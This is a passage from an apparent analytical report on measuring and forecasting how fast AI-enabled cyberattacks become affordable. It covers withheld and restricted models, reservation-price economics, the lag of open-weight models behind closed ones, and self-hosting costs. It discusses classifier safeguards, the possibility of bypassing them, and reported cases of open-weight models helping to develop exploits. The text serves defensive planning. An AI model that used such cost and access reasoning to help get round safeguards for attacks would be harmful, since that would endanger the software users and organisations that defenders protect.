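Cheap models also allow many more attempts at once. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million copies of Claude Fable 5 at the same time, or 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the smaller model can carry out an attack, far more people and programs can attempt it than one would expect from tests of the best model.

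A peak test works best first, to establish that an attack is possible and what it initially costs. A cost index can then help estimate how soon people with smaller budgets could afford it. If the cost of a $10,000 attack followed Epoch AI's slowing path, it would fall to $1,000 after about seven months and $100 after about 16. Defenders who plan for those dates will have fixed their systems early if costs fall more slowly, but those who plan for Zhu's nine years could be exposed for most of a decade if costs fall faster.

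The estimate needs frequent checks against real runs of both cheap and leading models on the same tasks, with enough attempts to detect low success rates. On the slowing path, costs fall by about two thirds in the first three months and 37-fold in the first year. A team that tested every quarter would overestimate the cost by at most a factor of about three, but one that tested annually could believe an attack still cost $10,000 when it cost $270.

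## Capabilities without a posted price: withheld, restricted and downloadable models

Every forecast in the last section started from a price, but in 2026 most buyers could not get some of the most capable models at any price. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 for the general public on 1 July.

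An index that collects prices on the first of each month would have missed the withdrawal, because Fable 5 wasn't yet on sale on 1 June and was back on sale at its original price on 1 July. A daily index needs a rule for the days when the model was unavailable. Carrying the $10 and $50 forward would be wrong, because nobody could buy at those prices. Marking the model as unavailable and recalculating the cost frontier from the models still on sale would be better. Levels of performance that only the two withdrawn models had reached would then have no price until one of them came back. Erol and colleagues' frontier, which never drops a model, would not have changed.

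### Prices that only some buyers can pay

Mythos models have list prices, but Anthropic chooses who may buy them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme that first offered Mythos Preview, in April 2026, to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that look after critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so many of these buyers probably paid less than the list price.

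| Model | Who could buy it | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Project Glasswing participants | $25 / $125 |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Invited organisations | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Vetted security and life science organisations | $8 / $40 |

The last two prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.1* and *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For approved buyers, the list price fell 68% in about seven months. The score on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, rose from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 to 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, so the price per token at constant capability fell by more than 68%.

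That price is useful to know for cyber defence, but it doesn't apply to anyone Anthropic turns away. An index should keep such prices in a separate series and record the terms of access with each one, because the terms can change while the price stays the same. Fortune (2026) reported that, for the last few days of June, the government let a small group use Mythos 5 while keeping its restrictions on Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

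### Models with no price at all

In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Unreleased models can already do valuable work. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic bore the cost of running that model, which had no posted price.

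Some people want the companies to sell products built on these models without offering the models themselves. An index could then track the price of a finished task, but it would measure little of what the underlying model could do for a different buyer.

In economics, the standard way to price a product before it goes on sale is to use its reservation price, the price at which demand for it would be zero. John Hicks proposed this method in 1940. When the product goes on sale, the index records a fall from the reservation price to the actual price. In principle, this would measure the change from impossible to possible, which threshold studies such as Epoch AI's leave out.

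Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, estimated the reservation price of a new breakfast cereal, Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. Hausman used sales data from US cities to estimate how demand for each cereal changed with its own price and its rivals' prices, then extended the new cereal's demand curve to the price at which nobody would buy it. This reservation price was $7.14, about twice the actual price of $3.48, and the lower end of the 95% interval was $4.75.

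No price in the data was as high as $7.14, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve beyond the observed prices. When Hausman assumed constant elasticity of substitution, a common simplification that treats all the cereals as equally good substitutes, the reservation price became infinite and the estimated benefit to buyers was about three times as large. Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, applied the same simplification and a more flexible curve to frozen juice sales from one grocery store, and the estimated benefits differed by a factor of about six.

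This example shows how much the shape of the demand curve matters. Suppose a new model sells for $50 per million output tokens, accounts for 10% of all spending on models, and would lose 2% of its sales if its price rose 1%. All three curves below fit these figures.

| Shape of the demand curve | Reservation price | Benefit to buyers, as a share of all spending on models |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $75 | 2.5% |
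| Exponential | Infinite | 5% |
| Constant elasticity | Infinite | 10% |

The benefit is s ÷ (2σ) with the straight line and s ÷ (σ − 1) with the constant-elasticity curve, where s is the model's share of spending and σ is the elasticity, here 2. We can't tell from sales at prices close to $50 which curve is right.

The estimated slope of the demand curve can be wrong even near the observed prices. In a comment published with Hausman's chapter, the economist Timothy Bresnahan objected that the method assumes no nationwide shifts in demand, such as those from an advertising campaign. If such shifts occurred, the estimated curve would be too steep and the estimated benefit too large.

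Hausman could estimate a reservation price for the cereal because he had records of people buying it. A model that a company has never sold has no sales or prices from which to estimate an elasticity, so any reservation price would be close to a guess. It also wouldn't help forecast misuse, because it measures the most that the keenest buyer would pay rather than what the capability would cost to obtain. An index should leave the price of a withheld model blank and record the date on which there was good evidence that the capability existed.

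The same theory covers products that disappear. In *Measuring Real Consumption and CPI Bias under Lockdown Conditions*, Diewert and Fox (2020) considered the many goods that nobody could buy during the pandemic. Statistical agencies were advised to impute the missing prices. As *Measuring Inflation During the Pandemic* summarises their argument, the implicit price of an unavailable good is very high, so imputation probably understates inflation. Diewert and Fox concede in *Measuring inflation under pandemic conditions* that agencies can't yet estimate these reservation prices at scale. Fable 5's would have been especially hard to estimate because the model was sold for only three days before its withdrawal.

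### How far open-weight models trail

People denied access by a developer may later get a similar capability from an open-weight model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the usual measure of this delay as the time since any proprietary model first reached the same score. Estimates differ even for a single model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and AISI, its British counterpart, both evaluated it.

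| Evaluator | What it measured | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber capability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, so its range of 4 to 7 months suggests that open-weight models were catching up. Epoch AI's figures don't show the same trend. It put the average lag in general capability at about three months in October 2025 and at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives its latest estimate for cyber capability, from October 2026, as 6 to 7 months. The tests differ, and a change of a month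 or two is too small to show whether the gap is narrowing or widening.

The true lag may be longer, because developers can train a model to do well on public tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But people who run private tests often use outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly lowers its score, so the private results may overstate the gap.

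All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that are already public, so the lag behind what Anthropic and OpenAI have internally must be longer. We also can't tell from a past lag when open-weight models will match today's best. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used and Fable 5 scored 60, and no open-weight model had yet closed that nine-point gap, so the time it would take was unknown. A sudden jump by a closed model, such as Mythos Preview's in cybersecurity, could lengthen the lag.

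### What a downloaded model costs

Many companies host open-weight models and post prices for them, and the indices in earlier sections use those prices. Somebody who downloads the model and runs it privately pays for hardware instead:

cost per million tokens = hardware cost per hour ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full speed × share of time in use)

The best open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would just fit on eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece. Suppose the eight chips rent for $24 an hour in total and can produce 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour. A million tokens then costs $3.33 if the chips are always busy, but $67 if they are busy 5% of the time, which is more than the $50 list price of GPT-6 Astra's output. A lone user usually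 can't keep the chips busy the way a host with thousands of customers can.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Someone who already owns a card pays only for the electricity to run them. If the card draws 500 watts and produces 50 tokens a second, a million tokens costs about 42 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but takes five and a half hours.

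Running a model well also takes skill. Even commercial hosts sometimes get it wrong, so beginners will too, which adds to the labour costs that token prices leave out. But unlike a hosted model, a downloaded model can't be taken away from its user, so an order like the one in June would not affect existing copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far.

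### When the cost falls in one step

In January 2025, Epoch AI described DeepSeek-R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A 30-fold fall would take 16 months at Epoch AI's average rate of decline, and almost seven years at the rate in Zhu's hedonic index. This one came with a single release, and a trend fitted to earlier prices would not have predicted when.

The newsletter Interconnects describes this as a general pattern in which the cost of a task falls a great deal once a permissively licensed open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. We should therefore expect costs to fall in a series of steps at different levels of capability, which Epoch AI's average smooths out.

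For people who had no access to a capability before, the price series begins when a model with that capability is released. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. An index could use that as a starting price.

The formula for time to affordability applies only once people can access a model, so a forecast for those without access has to add the wait for a release. If an open-weight model matches a restricted one after six months and the first successful attack costs $1,000, the cost reaches $100 about 17 months from now at Epoch AI's average rate. If the first attack already costs less than $100, the forecast depends only on the release date. In that case, defenders would learn more from how long open-weight models take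 to match restricted ones than from any price index.

### One model, two quality-adjusted prices

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price. Anthropic says in its launch announcement that Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When they flag one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

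This barely changes the cost per success for most buyers. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time with the full model and 60% with the weaker one. If 5% of attempts go to the weaker model, the overall success rate is 79%, and the cost per success rises from $1.25 to $1.27. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a difference that would raise the cost per success by about 1%.

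The same safeguards remove most of the model's value to somebody planning a cyberattack. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks when set to block flagged requests outright. The cost per success in those tests was therefore infinite, but they didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every bypass, and aims to make any that remain slow and costly. The cost per success would then be high but finite.

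Some legitimate buyers also lose out. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so biologists who paid for Fable 5 mostly got answers from the older model. The classifier Anthropic added before the July relaunch also flags harmless coding requests more often. The price per token didn't change, so the quality-adjusted price rose slightly for programmers.

A hedonic regression would miss all of this, even with a safeguard variable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same price, so this pair would give safeguards a market value of zero. Anthropic limits access to Mythos 5 by vetting buyers, not by charging more, so a criminal willing to pay ten times the price never appears in the data. The index keeper has to measure two success rates directly for each model, one for ordinary work and one for the misuse in question.

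Models can rank differently by capability than by the help users can get from them. CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models, but found that its safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that nobody controls access to open-weight models after their release. So an attacker may get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger closed one.

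Published scores don't yet allow this comparison. Anthropic's cybersecurity results for its latest models cover the Mythos versions, which approved buyers use, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. To estimate a misuser's cost, evaluators would also need to run the same tests on the versions of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 that the public can buy.
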